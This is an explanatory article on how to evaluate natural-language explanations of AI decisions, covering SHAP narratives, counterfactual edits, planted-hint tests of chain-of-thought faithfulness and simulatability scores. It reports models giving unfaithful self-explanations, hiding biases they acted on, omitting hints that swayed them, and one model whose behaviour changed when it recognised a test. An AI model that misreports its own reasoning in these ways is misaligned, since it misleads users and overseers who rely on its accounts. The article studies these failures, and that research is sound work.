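# How to evaluate natural-language explanations of AI decisions for faithfulness, completeness and user satisfaction

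## What explanations in words are and what they can be judged on

A natural-language explanation of an AI decision gives the reasons, in ordinary sentences, for a machine-learning model's output, such as a diagnosis, a credit score or the answer to a question. Such explanations are part of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make the workings of models understandable to people. Most older XAI methods produce numbers, charts or highlighted words, which many doctors, loan officers and regulators lack the statistical training to read. Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text to continue a passage word by word, can write the explanation as prose. They will also explain their own answers when a user asks.

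Explanations in words tend to read well whether or not they are accurate, so evaluating them is necessary but easy to get wrong. For years, much of the field did little evaluation. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method. One in three offered only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, and one in five tested the method with users.

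### Kinds of explanation

A self-explanation is a language model's explanation of its own answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) contains an example. Researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, how it had added 36 and 59. Claude described the longhand method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Inside the model, the researchers found a different method, in which one path estimated the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the two combined to give 95.

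The "true reasoning" behind a self-explanation is the computation that produced the answer, but people can disagree about how much detail that includes. In the opinion paper *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) pointed out that the language-processing field has no standard definition of a model's reasoning process. Many tests implicitly rely on the assumption that two models reason alike if and only if they make the same predictions. Longhand addition and Claude's parallel paths yield the same sums, so on that assumption the reply about carrying the 1 would be hard to fault, even though it is false as a description of the mechanism. Many evaluators settle for checking whether an explanation correctly identifies which parts of the input changed the output, in which direction and by how much.

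A chain of thought is the text a language model writes on the way to its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, describes the process as first generating a reasoning text *r* from a question *x*, then generating the answer from *x* and *r* together. A chain of thought can therefore contribute to the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. The true reasoning is whatever process led from the question to the answer, and that process may or may not have used the written steps. Anthropic observed both cases in Claude. When Claude worked out the square root of 0.64, its internal activity included the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes reported a calculation of which the researchers could find no trace.

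*LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) classifies chain of thought as understandable by design. The cosine example is a reason to be cautious about that classification. Jacovi and Goldberg had already warned that calling a method "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it.

In the remaining kind of explanation, one language model puts another model's feature attributions into words. A feature is one part of the input, such as a patient's age, and a feature attribution is a set of numbers saying how much each feature contributed to an output. SHAP, a common method, borrows from game theory. It compares the model's output with and without a feature, does so for every combination of the other features, and takes a weighted average:

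$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *f(S)* is the output when the model has only the features in *S*, and φ*ᵢ* is the contribution of feature *i*. Suppose a model gives a risk of 20 with no information, 50 with age alone, 30 with blood pressure alone and 70 with both. Age adds 30 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 35. Blood pressure adds 10 when it comes first and 20 when it comes second, so its value is 15. The starting value and the two contributions sum to the output (20 + 35 + 15 = 70). LIME, the other common method, varies the input around a single case and fits a simple model to the results.

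Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) built a typical pipeline in *Quality Without Usefulness*. A model made of many decision trees forecasts a household's weekly electricity use, SHAP splits each forecast into contributions, and a language model turns the numbers into at most six bullet points. The reasoning to be explained is the forecasting model's, since the language model had no part in the forecast. Errors can enter when SHAP calculates the contributions and when the language model describes them.

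The text may not match the numbers it is meant to explain. This is fairly easy to check. In the method described in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026), a language model extracts the rank, sign and value that the text gives for each feature, and the evaluator compares them with the SHAP table. In a credit case in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), three of the text's four checkable claims were wrong. It blamed a high risk rating partly on the applicant's age, income and reason for borrowing, although the attributions showed all three lowering the risk. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), more expensive language models were more accurate, but even the weaker ones gave at least 90% of feature values correctly. The weaker models' worse mistakes came from distorting the facts to fit the decision, for instance by presenting a student's favourable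 features as risks.

The attributions can also misrepresent the model. Bilal and colleagues note that they can shift after a slight change to the input even when the prediction stays the same, and that they do not capture a model's inner workings. A text can therefore match its SHAP table in every detail and still misdescribe the model. Attributions are nonetheless commonly used to judge explanations, including those a model gives for its own decisions. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) computes SHAP values for a language model's credit decisions and compares them with the reasons the model gives.

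### Four properties

What follows depends on the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, for which Jacovi and Goldberg's paper is the usual reference. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because the judge acts on reasons the model never used.

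Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation approximates a model's reasoning and loses information, so the two will diverge for some inputs. If faithfulness is all or nothing, one such input refutes the whole method, and researchers had been refuting method after method this way. Jacovi and Goldberg called strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and proposed asking where a method is faithful enough to be useful. It might be faithful enough for judging the tone of film reviews but not for answering questions, or for one group of similar inputs but not for another.

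Completeness is the share of what influenced the output that the explanation mentions. Nauta and colleagues distinguish it from faithfulness, which they call correctness. In their terms, a correct explanation contains "nothing but the truth" and a complete one contains "the whole truth". Much of the disagreement about chains of thought concerns this difference. A common test plants a hint in the question and counts the chain of thought as unfaithful if the hint changed the answer but the text doesn't mention it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that any text must compress a computation spread across a large network, so a missing hint may only show that the text is incomplete. The objection is consistent with these definitions, but the omission still matters to someone who needed to know about the hint.

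An explanation can be complete and still be hard to read. In tests of *NEURON* (2026), a system for explaining clinical predictions, the raw SHAP values accounted for the model's whole output but scored 0.27 out of 1 on sense-making. A written version covered 94% of the total attribution and scored 0.79.

User satisfaction is a reader's own judgement, after using an explanation, that it was adequate. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, define it as the degree to which users feel they understand the system. They separate it from "goodness", which an independent reviewer can assess from a checklist without using the system. Their questionnaire includes the statement that the explanation "seems complete". Agreement with that statement measures perceived completeness, the reader's feeling that enough was said. Perceived completeness belongs with satisfaction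 because a reader has no list of what was left out. The two were also related across the 30 scenarios in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025), where people who were satisfied also tended to rate completeness and trust highly.

Any of the four can be high while the other three are low. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) describes a hypothetical language model that predicts epilepsy. The model explains its prediction by citing white blood cell count and serotonin, which a physician finds plausible, but the prediction rests on irrelevant details such as the days since the last visit or the weekday of the appointment. Suppose, to extend the example, that the days since the last visit account for most of the prediction and the weekday for a little of it.

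- **Faithfulness alone:** "The appointment is on a Tuesday." The weekday did move the prediction. The physician finds the reason absurd and useless, and the main factor is missing.
- **Plausibility alone:** "The blood results suggest epilepsy." This sounds right, but the model ignored the blood results and the sentence mentions nothing that counted. A physician who wanted to know which result, and how abnormal it was, goes away unsatisfied.
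- **Completeness alone:** a printout of all sixty fields in the record, each presented as a major reason for the prediction. The factors that mattered are in there somewhere. Most of the claims are false, and nobody could believe the list or use it.
- **Satisfaction alone:** "Referral code 14", an input the model ignores. A clerk who needs an entry for the "reason" box on a form doubts that a code has anything to do with epilepsy, but the box is now full and the clerk calls the explanation adequate.

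The clerk is a contrived figure, because satisfied readers usually believe what they have read. That is part of the trouble with asking them.

### Why fluent text invites the confusion

Language models learn to imitate text that people wrote. Developers then commonly train them on human ratings of their answers. Agarwal and colleagues argue that this second stage rewards whatever seems coherent to the rater, which amounts to training for plausibility. Neither stage checks an explanation against the computation it describes. Claude's account of how it adds numbers is consistent with this. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating human explanations, but had to learn to do arithmetic "in its head" without any such guide.

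Researchers disagree about whether models have any special knowledge of their own workings. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, hold that they do not, because a model generates its explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, provide partial evidence that they do. Self-explanations helped other models predict how the explaining model would answer related questions, and helped more than explanations from outside models did. However, between 5% and 15% of the self-explanations were highly misleading. Self-explanations therefore probably carry some real information, but a reader cannot tell from a single explanation whether it is informative or misleading.

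Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it more closely, because they see the text and not the computation. Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, since people who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Nauta and colleagues point out that an odd-looking explanation may be wrong, or may correctly describe a model that decides for odd reasons. The Tuesday explanation correctly describes such a model, but a panel of physicians would rate it below the false explanation about blood results.

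### An invented case

Mayne and colleagues illustrate faithfulness with two patients whose descriptions differ only in age. A language model predicts that only one has heart disease, so a faithful explanation should mention age. The following case is similar but invented, and it uses round numbers.

A language model reads a patient's description and answers that the patient has heart disease. Its answers can vary from run to run, so an evaluator puts the question many times and records the share of "disease" answers. The evaluator then changes one factor in the description, asks again, and notes how many percentage points the share has moved. That movement is the factor's effect. The model's explanation reads: "The chest pain, the ST segment and the cholesterol level point to heart disease." (The ST segment is a stretch of the electrocardiogram, the trace of the heart's electrical activity.)

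| Factor changed | Effect, in percentage points | In the explanation? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 40 | no |
| Chest pain | 30 | yes |
| ST segment | 20 | yes |
| Blood pressure | 5 | no |
| Cholesterol | 5 | yes |

Two of the three reasons in that sentence did drive the answer. The third, cholesterol, hardly mattered, though the wording gives it equal weight, and the sentence omits age, which mattered most. A cardiologist would find nothing strange in the sentence and could not detect either fault without the middle column.

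The numbers are also simpler than real ones. Changing one factor at a time cannot show that age counts for more when the patient also has chest pain. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier tests for this limitation.

### Matching questions to tests

| An evaluator's question | What it concerns | Kind of test that can answer it | In the heart-disease case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it true of the model? | Faithfulness | Change the stated factors and watch the output; see whether the explanation helps an observer predict the model; compare it with the computation inside | Does the answer depend on cholesterol? |
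| Is anything missing? | Completeness | Measure the effect of every factor, then see which ones the text mentions | Does the text mention age? |
| Do people like it? | Plausibility and user satisfaction | Ask readers how convincing it is, and give users a questionnaire after they have worked with it | Does the cardiologist feel that enough was said? |
| Does it help them? | Performance at a task | Give people the same task with and without the explanation and compare the results | Do doctors catch more of the model's mistakes? |

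Only the last two questions require human participants, and the choice of participants depends on the purpose. Nauta and colleagues summarise a widely used scheme by the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, which has three levels: computed measures without participants, simplified tasks done by lay people, and real work done by domain experts.

A good result on one criterion does not carry over to another. For example, an explanation can help people without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when punctuation was highlighted, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights had nothing to do with how the model worked.

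An explanation can also score well for text quality and fail to help its reader. Lukassen and colleagues tested electricity-forecast explanations of a type that had scored at least 4 out of 5 for text quality, using language models in place of human readers. Across five tasks, including estimating how far off a forecast was, the explanations never improved the models' accuracy, but the models' confidence rose. It is still unclear how people would have done.

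## Changing the input to see whether the stated reasons matter

If an explanation gives cholesterol as a reason for a diagnosis, changing the cholesterol level should have some effect on the answer. An evaluator can check this without access to the model's internals by editing the description of the patient and asking the question again. Many faithfulness tests work this way, but they differ in what the evaluator edits and how finely they measure the change in the answer.

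### The procedure

The effects in the invented heart-disease case came from changing one factor at a time and recording how far the share of "disease" answers moved. The full procedure puts that measurement between a list and a comparison:

1. List the factors in the description that could bear on the answer: age, chest pain, ST segment, blood pressure and cholesterol. Do this before reading the explanation, because a list drawn from the explanation will lack whatever the explanation omits.
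2. Measure each factor's effect, using realistic values and putting both versions of the question equally often. Age has its effect of 40 points if, say, 85% of the original answers are "disease" and 45% are with a younger patient. Where a factor has several plausible values, try several and take the average.
3. Check whether the explanation gives each factor as a reason. A phrase that only restates the patient's age doesn't count.
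4. Compare the effects with the mentions.

Small effects take many runs to detect. Suppose 50 runs of the original question give 85% "disease" and 50 runs with a changed cholesterol level give 80%. The 95% margin of error on that 5-point difference is about 15 points either way, so cholesterol may have no effect. Bringing the margin down to 5 points takes about 440 runs of each version. The effects of age and chest pain would be clear after 50 runs of each.

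### Inserting a word

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) automates the idea. In its counterfactual test, a program inserts a word or short phrase into the input and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the insertion presumably mattered, so the explanation of the new answer should mention it. The explanation counts as unfaithful if it contains none of the inserted words.

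One of their models had to decide whether a sentence followed from a description, contradicted it, or did neither. The description was of a man in a black suit playing with a symphony orchestra. For "A tall person in a suit", the model answered "neither" and explained that not all men are tall. After the program inserted "blue" before "suit", the model switched to "contradiction". That answer is sensible because the suit is black, but the model's explanation was that a man is not a tall person.

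The program inserted random adjectives and adverbs, as well as words chosen by a second neural network trained to find insertions that change the answer. Together, the two methods found an insertion that changed the answer but went unmentioned in the explanation for as many as 37% of items in the sentence-comparison task and 59% in a set of common-sense questions. The program had many attempts at each item and needed only one success, so more attempts would have raised these percentages. They therefore do not estimate how often the explanations are unfaithful. A model that passes the test may also be unfaithful in ways the insertions did not expose.

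The same paper also includes a test in the opposite direction, in which the evaluator builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. On a task of spotting which of two sentences violates common sense, up to 40% of explanations failed. The test works only when explanations have a predictable form, and Atanasova and colleagues found no way to build the new inputs for one of their three datasets.

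### From yes or no to a correlation

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, objected that the counterfactual test treats every insertion as either decisive or irrelevant. An insertion that moves an answer's probability from 49% to 51% counts as decisive, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% counts as irrelevant. In the heart-disease case, a yes-or-no test would register only age. It would miss the chest pain, even though changing it lowers the share of "disease" answers from 85% to 55%, because "disease" is still the most common answer.

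They also pointed out that a model could pass the test every time by repeating the whole input as its explanation, because the explanation would then always include the inserted word. A useful explanation also has to leave out what didn't matter to the decision.

Their correlational counterfactual test deals with both problems. For each insertion *i*, the evaluator records its impact *Iᵢ* and whether the explanation mentions it (*Mᵢ* is 1 if it does and 0 if not), then calculates the ordinary correlation between the two:

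$$r = \frac{\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)(M_i-\bar M)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (I_i-\bar I)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (M_i-\bar M)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. Impact is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. When there are only two answers, this equals the size of the change in the share of either one, so it matches the effect in the heart-disease table. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means a mention carries no information about impact.

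In the heart-disease case the correlation is between effects of 40, 30, 20, 5 and 5 and mentions of 0, 1, 1, 0 and 1. The three factors in the explanation have an average effect of 18.3 points and the two missing ones 22.5. The standard deviation of all five effects is 13.8, and for a yes-or-no variable the formula reduces to

$$r = \frac{18.3-22.5}{13.8}\times\sqrt{\frac{3\times 2}{5^2}} \approx -0.15$$

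The explanation is therefore no guide to which factors mattered. If anything, the ones it leaves out mattered slightly more. Replacing "cholesterol" with "age" in the explanation would raise the correlation to 0.89. With only five factors, one word can change the result that much, so the correlation for a single explanation is a rough indication at best. Siegel and colleagues calculated theirs over whole datasets. An explanation that listed all five factors would have no score, because a correlation requires some factors to be mentioned and others left out.

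The two ways of scoring can rank explanations in opposite orders. With the largest Llama 2 model, Siegel and colleagues found that explanations omitted an answer-changing insertion in 24% of cases on common-sense questions and 29% on sentence comparison. By that measure, the common-sense explanations look slightly more faithful, but their correlation was only 0.08, compared with 0.41 for sentence comparison. The common-sense explanations were long and repeated much of the question, so they mentioned words that changed the answer and words that didn't at similar rates.

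### Wordiness and model size

The correlation has a bias of its own, which Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, traced by testing 75 models. Random insertions rarely change an answer. On one dataset only 1.4% of them changed the answer of a large Qwen model. When important insertions are that rare, mentioning unimportant ones lowers the correlation much more than omitting important ones does, and short explanations come out ahead. Invented figures for 1,000 insertions, of which 20 change the answer, show how this happens:

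| | Short explanations | Long explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the 20 that mattered | 8 times (40%) | 18 times (90%) |
| Mention the 980 that did not | 20 times (2%) | 392 times (40%) |
| Correlation | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| Area score | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The area score in the last row, which Siegel and colleagues call F-AUROC, does not depend on how rare the important insertions are. To calculate it, they asked each model for explanations of several lengths, plotted the two mention rates against each other, and measured the area under the line joining the points. A score of 0.5 means the mentions are uninformative, and 1 is perfect.

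Within each family of models, the larger ones scored higher, and all the measures improved with accuracy on the task. Mayne and colleagues later used a different measure and found that faithfulness rose with size among the Qwen 3 models but showed no clear trend among proprietary ones. Siegel and colleagues were cautious about their result because their tasks tested everyday common sense, where an accurate model's real reasons are probably also reasons that people like to hear. The trend might not hold on tasks where the real reasons conflict with the ones people like.

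The 2025 paper also simplified the correlational test by returning to a yes-or-no measure of impact while keeping the correlation. The simpler version accounted for 92% of the variation in the original and works for models that do not expose their probabilities. Developers can also train models on a similar measure. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes rewarding a model for mentioning an inserted factor if it changed the answer and for leaving it out if it did not. Siegel and colleagues had warned that a model trained on their tests might learn to fill its explanations with adjectives and adverbs, since those are the only words the tests insert.

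### Changing a whole concept

People usually ask whether something like a patient's symptoms or an applicant's gender influenced a decision, and seldom ask about a single adjective. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) edited inputs at that level in *Walk the Talk?*. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a man of 54 and a woman of 26. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the genders, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, character and skills, but never gender.

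In the full method, a second language model lists the concepts in a question and writes edited versions with one concept replaced or removed. The evaluated model then answers each version 50 times. Each concept *C* gets two numbers. The first is its effect on the answers:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|V'|}\sum_{v'\in V'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y\mid x_{v\to v'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\bigr)$$

Here *x* is the question, *v* is the concept's present value, *V′* is the set of alternative values, and *P(Y | x)* is the distribution of the model's answers. *D*ₖₗ, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they become more different. In the heart-disease case it would be about 0.43 for age and 0.01 for cholesterol.

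The other number, the concept's weight, is the share of explanations that imply the concept mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between effect and weight across the concepts in a question. With so few concepts per question and only 50 answers per version, separate estimates would be noisy, so Matton and colleagues fitted one statistical model to the whole dataset. They assumed that similar concepts have effects of similar size. For example, if gender sways one hiring decision, it probably sways others, though not always in the same direction.

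They applied the method to 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams:

| | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |

GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored highest on both, but the uncertainty is large. On the stereotype questions, the 90% interval was 0.42 to 1.00 for GPT-3.5 and 0.24 to 0.86 for GPT-4o, so the ranking could easily be due to sampling chance.

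The results for individual concepts are more useful. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man were helping with a bake sale. One checked the oven, the other asked for help with measurements, and the researchers asked GPT-4o who was generally incompetent. It nearly always declined to choose, and its explanations cited the ambiguity of the men's actions. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently chose the man who had asked for help, although his actions were just as ambiguous. The explanations always mentioned the men's actions, which had an effect of 0.03, and never mentioned wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. Matton and colleagues attribute this to safety training, which teaches models to avoid judgements about social groups. GPT-3.5, which had the best score, more often hid an actual bias, which is arguably a worse fault.

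The medical questions produced similar mismatches. In a question about a young woman who collapsed at cheerleading practice, her mental state on arrival affected Claude's choice of treatment more than any other concept. The explanations never mentioned her mental state but always mentioned her vital signs, which had about a fifth as much effect.

### Planting a hint

Planted-hint tests, which gave rise to the dispute over incomplete chains of thought, add a hint to the input that the model should not follow, such as a user's guess or a leaked answer key. The disclosure rate is how often the chain of thought mentions the hint when the model switches to the hinted answer.

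Turpin and colleagues introduced the approach in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they gave models sample questions whose correct answers followed a positional pattern, or attributed an answer to an authority. These cues swayed the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them. The stereotype questions that Matton and colleagues used also came from Turpin and colleagues. Those questions include weak evidence about each person, which the model can cite as a respectable reason for a biased choice.

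In 2025 Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which learn to write a long chain of thought before answering. They put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions from two standard exams, MMLU and GPQA. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length was not a sign of faithfulness. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

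Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential only if the model changed its answer and landed on the hinted option. This happened in 10,276 of 35,856 hinted runs, or 29%. Disclosure varied widely with the type of hint:

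| What the prompt claimed | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The remaining hint moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, which left no wording for a chain of thought to mention.

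Disclosure rates for individual models ranged from 40% to 90%. DeepSeek-R1 reached 75%, nearly twice the figure from Chen and colleagues. Young offers three possible reasons: the new hints were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the criteria for a disclosure were looser. The criteria do matter, since the disclosure rate was 54% when the language model Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion, but it was 97% under a procedure that began by accepting any chain of thought with suitable keywords. A disclosure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the wording of the hint and the rule for counting a mention.

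Someone who reads only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87% of the chains of thought but only 29% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. A simpler possibility is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

Reasoning models seem to be better than other models at mentioning planted cues. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), Chua and Evans found that reasoning models did so significantly more often, even after allowing for false positives.

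Zaman and Srivastava tried to show that many chains of thought that don't mention the hint are only incomplete. They sampled 128 responses per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* responses mentioned the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, one small model, Gemma 3 4B, came close to 90% at *k* = 16. The other small models stayed below 50%, and more samples hardly raised the chance for any of them when the hint was hidden in data tags or visual markers. Even a model that mentioned the hint at random in one response out of eight would reach 88% after 16 tries, and a user normally reads only one response.

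Another of their experiments is more persuasive. They took chains of thought that a model had written under the influence of a hint but that did not mention the hint, and placed them after the original question without the hint. The hinted answer still became more likely, so the written reasoning had carried part of the hint's influence. A reader of this reasoning sees an argument that did push the model towards its answer, but does not learn why the model argued that way.

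### Noise, odd edits and the request itself

Herrewijnen and colleagues consider tests of this kind unsuitable for self-explanations, partly because a language model can give different answers and explanations to an identical question, so a single run is weak evidence. Repeated sampling largely solves this problem. Siegel and colleagues, and Young, instead switched off random sampling, so that the model always picks its most probable next word. That removes most of the variation, but the results then describe a setting that many users do not have.

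Sensitivity to wording is harder to handle, because more runs will not remove it. Removing a comma or changing the spacing or capitalisation can change a model's answer, so a large effect may have little to do with the meaning of an edit. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend measuring this sensitivity separately. In the heart-disease case, an evaluator could make several edits with no medical meaning and record how far each one moves the share of "disease". If some move it by 6 points, the evaluator cannot distinguish the 5-point effects of blood pressure and cholesterol from noise.

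Researchers disagree over what an explanation should contain in such cases. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, a man is sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the model must decide whether the man is outdoors. Adding the word "greyish" to describe the building moved the model from almost certain that the text did not settle the question to 94% confident that he was outdoors. The model's explanation cited the sweeping. Siegel and colleagues call it unfaithful because it does not indicate that "greyish" mattered. Atanasova and colleagues had allowed for another possibility, that an inserted word can shift a model's attention to a different part of the input, which then becomes the real basis of the answer. They expected this to be rare but did not test it. The distinction matters to evaluators interested in the model's reasoning, but not to those who only want to know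 what the answer depends on.

Edited inputs can also be unnatural. Random insertions mostly produce strange sentences, and a model may react to the strangeness or refuse to answer. To reduce this problem, Siegel and colleagues kept the most natural-sounding 20% of insertions in 2024, and only the top 5% in 2025 after finding that many of the 20% were still highly unnatural. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) describes having GPT write 20 coherent insertions for each item. Neither approach guarantees realistic inputs. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast-cancer records, it produced medically inconsistent patients. They preferred to compare real records that differ in one or two features, which is the safest choice where enough records exist.

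Removing information can also make the result ambiguous, because a model can fill the gap from general knowledge. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that models may still predict a text's sentiment after every word expressing it has been removed. An unchanged answer could mean that the words cited in the explanation didn't affect the original answer, or that the model guessed what was missing. Replacing a value avoids some of this ambiguity, but Matton and colleagues chose removal for their medical questions because it is hard to judge the significance of a slightly different test result.

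Finally, asking for an explanation can change the answer. Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that the largest Llama 2 model was right 85.5% of the time on a sentence comparison task when it answered first, and 74.9% when it explained first. On another task, the order changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Asking for the answer first prevents the explanation from influencing it, but the instruction to explain is still in the prompt. The best check is to measure the effects of changing the input with and without that instruction. If they differ, the explanation may be faithful to a decision that the model would not have made in ordinary use.

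### When hints stop working

Planted hints are informative only when the model follows them, and better experimental design will not solve this problem. Mayne and colleagues argue that stronger models will follow hints less and less often, which they call the vanishing signal problem. If a hint changed 1% of answers to Young's 498 questions, only about five cases would be left for estimating a disclosure rate.

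Young's results do not yet show the signal disappearing. Depending on the model, hints changed 20% to 45% of answers, averaged over the hint types, and the three least accurate models were among the four that hints influenced least. But the hints were blunt, and the models were openly available ones from early 2026 or before. The more capable models released since could behave differently.

Mayne and colleagues support their argument by quoting Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, the safety report published with that model in 2025: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, from October 2025, describes the model's visible reasoning as having an "uncertain degree of accuracy". The Sonnet card does report a related experiment, in which researchers weakened the model's internal signals associated with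 recognising a scenario as artificial. In some scenarios, the model then misbehaved more often. Its behaviour thus depended partly on whether it took a situation to be real, and Anthropic was concerned that this could happen without the model mentioning it in its text.

The vanishing signal matters much less for tests that change ordinary factors. However capable a model becomes, its diagnosis has to depend on something in the patient's description, so changing the relevant details will still produce effects to compare with the explanation. Mayne and colleagues' own measure, normalized simulatability gain, likewise doesn't require the model to make a mistake. It scores an explanation by how much it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions.

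## Measuring whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model

An explanation that states which factors a model actually uses should help a reader predict the model's answers to other inputs. In the invented heart-disease case, the explanation left out age, so a reader would expect a younger patient with the same symptoms to get the same answer, but the share of "disease" answers falls by 40 percentage points when the patient is younger.

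Simulatability is how well an observer, either a person or another model, can predict a model's outputs. A simulatability test evaluates the explanation as a whole, so the evaluator needs no rule for what counts as mentioning a factor, and an explanation can earn credit for describing how factors combine. However, the result also depends on the observer's own knowledge and habits.

### Explanations that give the answer away

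In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave two reasons why a predictor's accuracy after reading an explanation is not enough to show that the explanation helped. The predictor might have been right without it because the question was easy, or the explanation might reveal the answer, which they call leakage. In one example, the question asked what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and a model's explanation was that "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted". Anyone who read that could pick "exhaustion" from the list of choices without learning how the model chose it.

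Leakage is not a fault in itself. Hase and colleagues estimated that explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time on common-sense questions and 97% on sentence comparison. They therefore adjusted for it. Their predictor, a small language model called T5, made three predictions for each item, from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the predictor gets the answer from the explanation alone. The leakage-adjusted score (LAS) gives leaking and non-leaking explanations equal weight:

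$$\mathrm{LAS}=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\Delta_{\text{leaking}}+\Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\right)$$

Each Δ is the group's gain in accuracy from adding the explanation to the question. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and accuracy rises from 70% to 95% for those but falls from 60% to 55% for the other 20. The plain average gain is 19 points, while LAS is (25 − 5) / 2 = 10.

The adjustment can reverse a ranking. On the common-sense questions, T5 predicted one model's answers 92% of the time when given the model's explanations, and people's answers 90% of the time when given theirs. After adjustment, the model scored −1.3 and the people scored 14.7. Crowd workers' ratings of the explanations were of little help here, because leakage was the best predictor of a high rating.

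*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) argues that the averaging can fail when leakage is frequent. If 97% of explanations leak, for example, half of the score depends on the remaining 3%. Other researchers have tried to keep leakage out of the test altogether. In the benchmark *ALMANACS* (2023), the predictor sees examples with explanations, but never the explanation of the item it has to predict. Sun trains one predictor with explanations and another without, and uses only explanations that list parts of the input, since these contain only what the predictor can already see.

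### Asking about a different question

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, had the predictor answer a different question from the one the model had explained. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will infer that it would also say "yes" for penguins. Chen and colleagues call this property counterfactual simulatability. For each explanation, a language model writes several related questions, and the predictor decides what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each. Questions for which it implies nothing drop out. Two scores describe the set *C\** that remains:

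$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{questions in } C^* \text{ where the model gives the implied answer}}{|C^*|}$$

$$\text{generality}=1-\text{average similarity between two questions in } C^*$$

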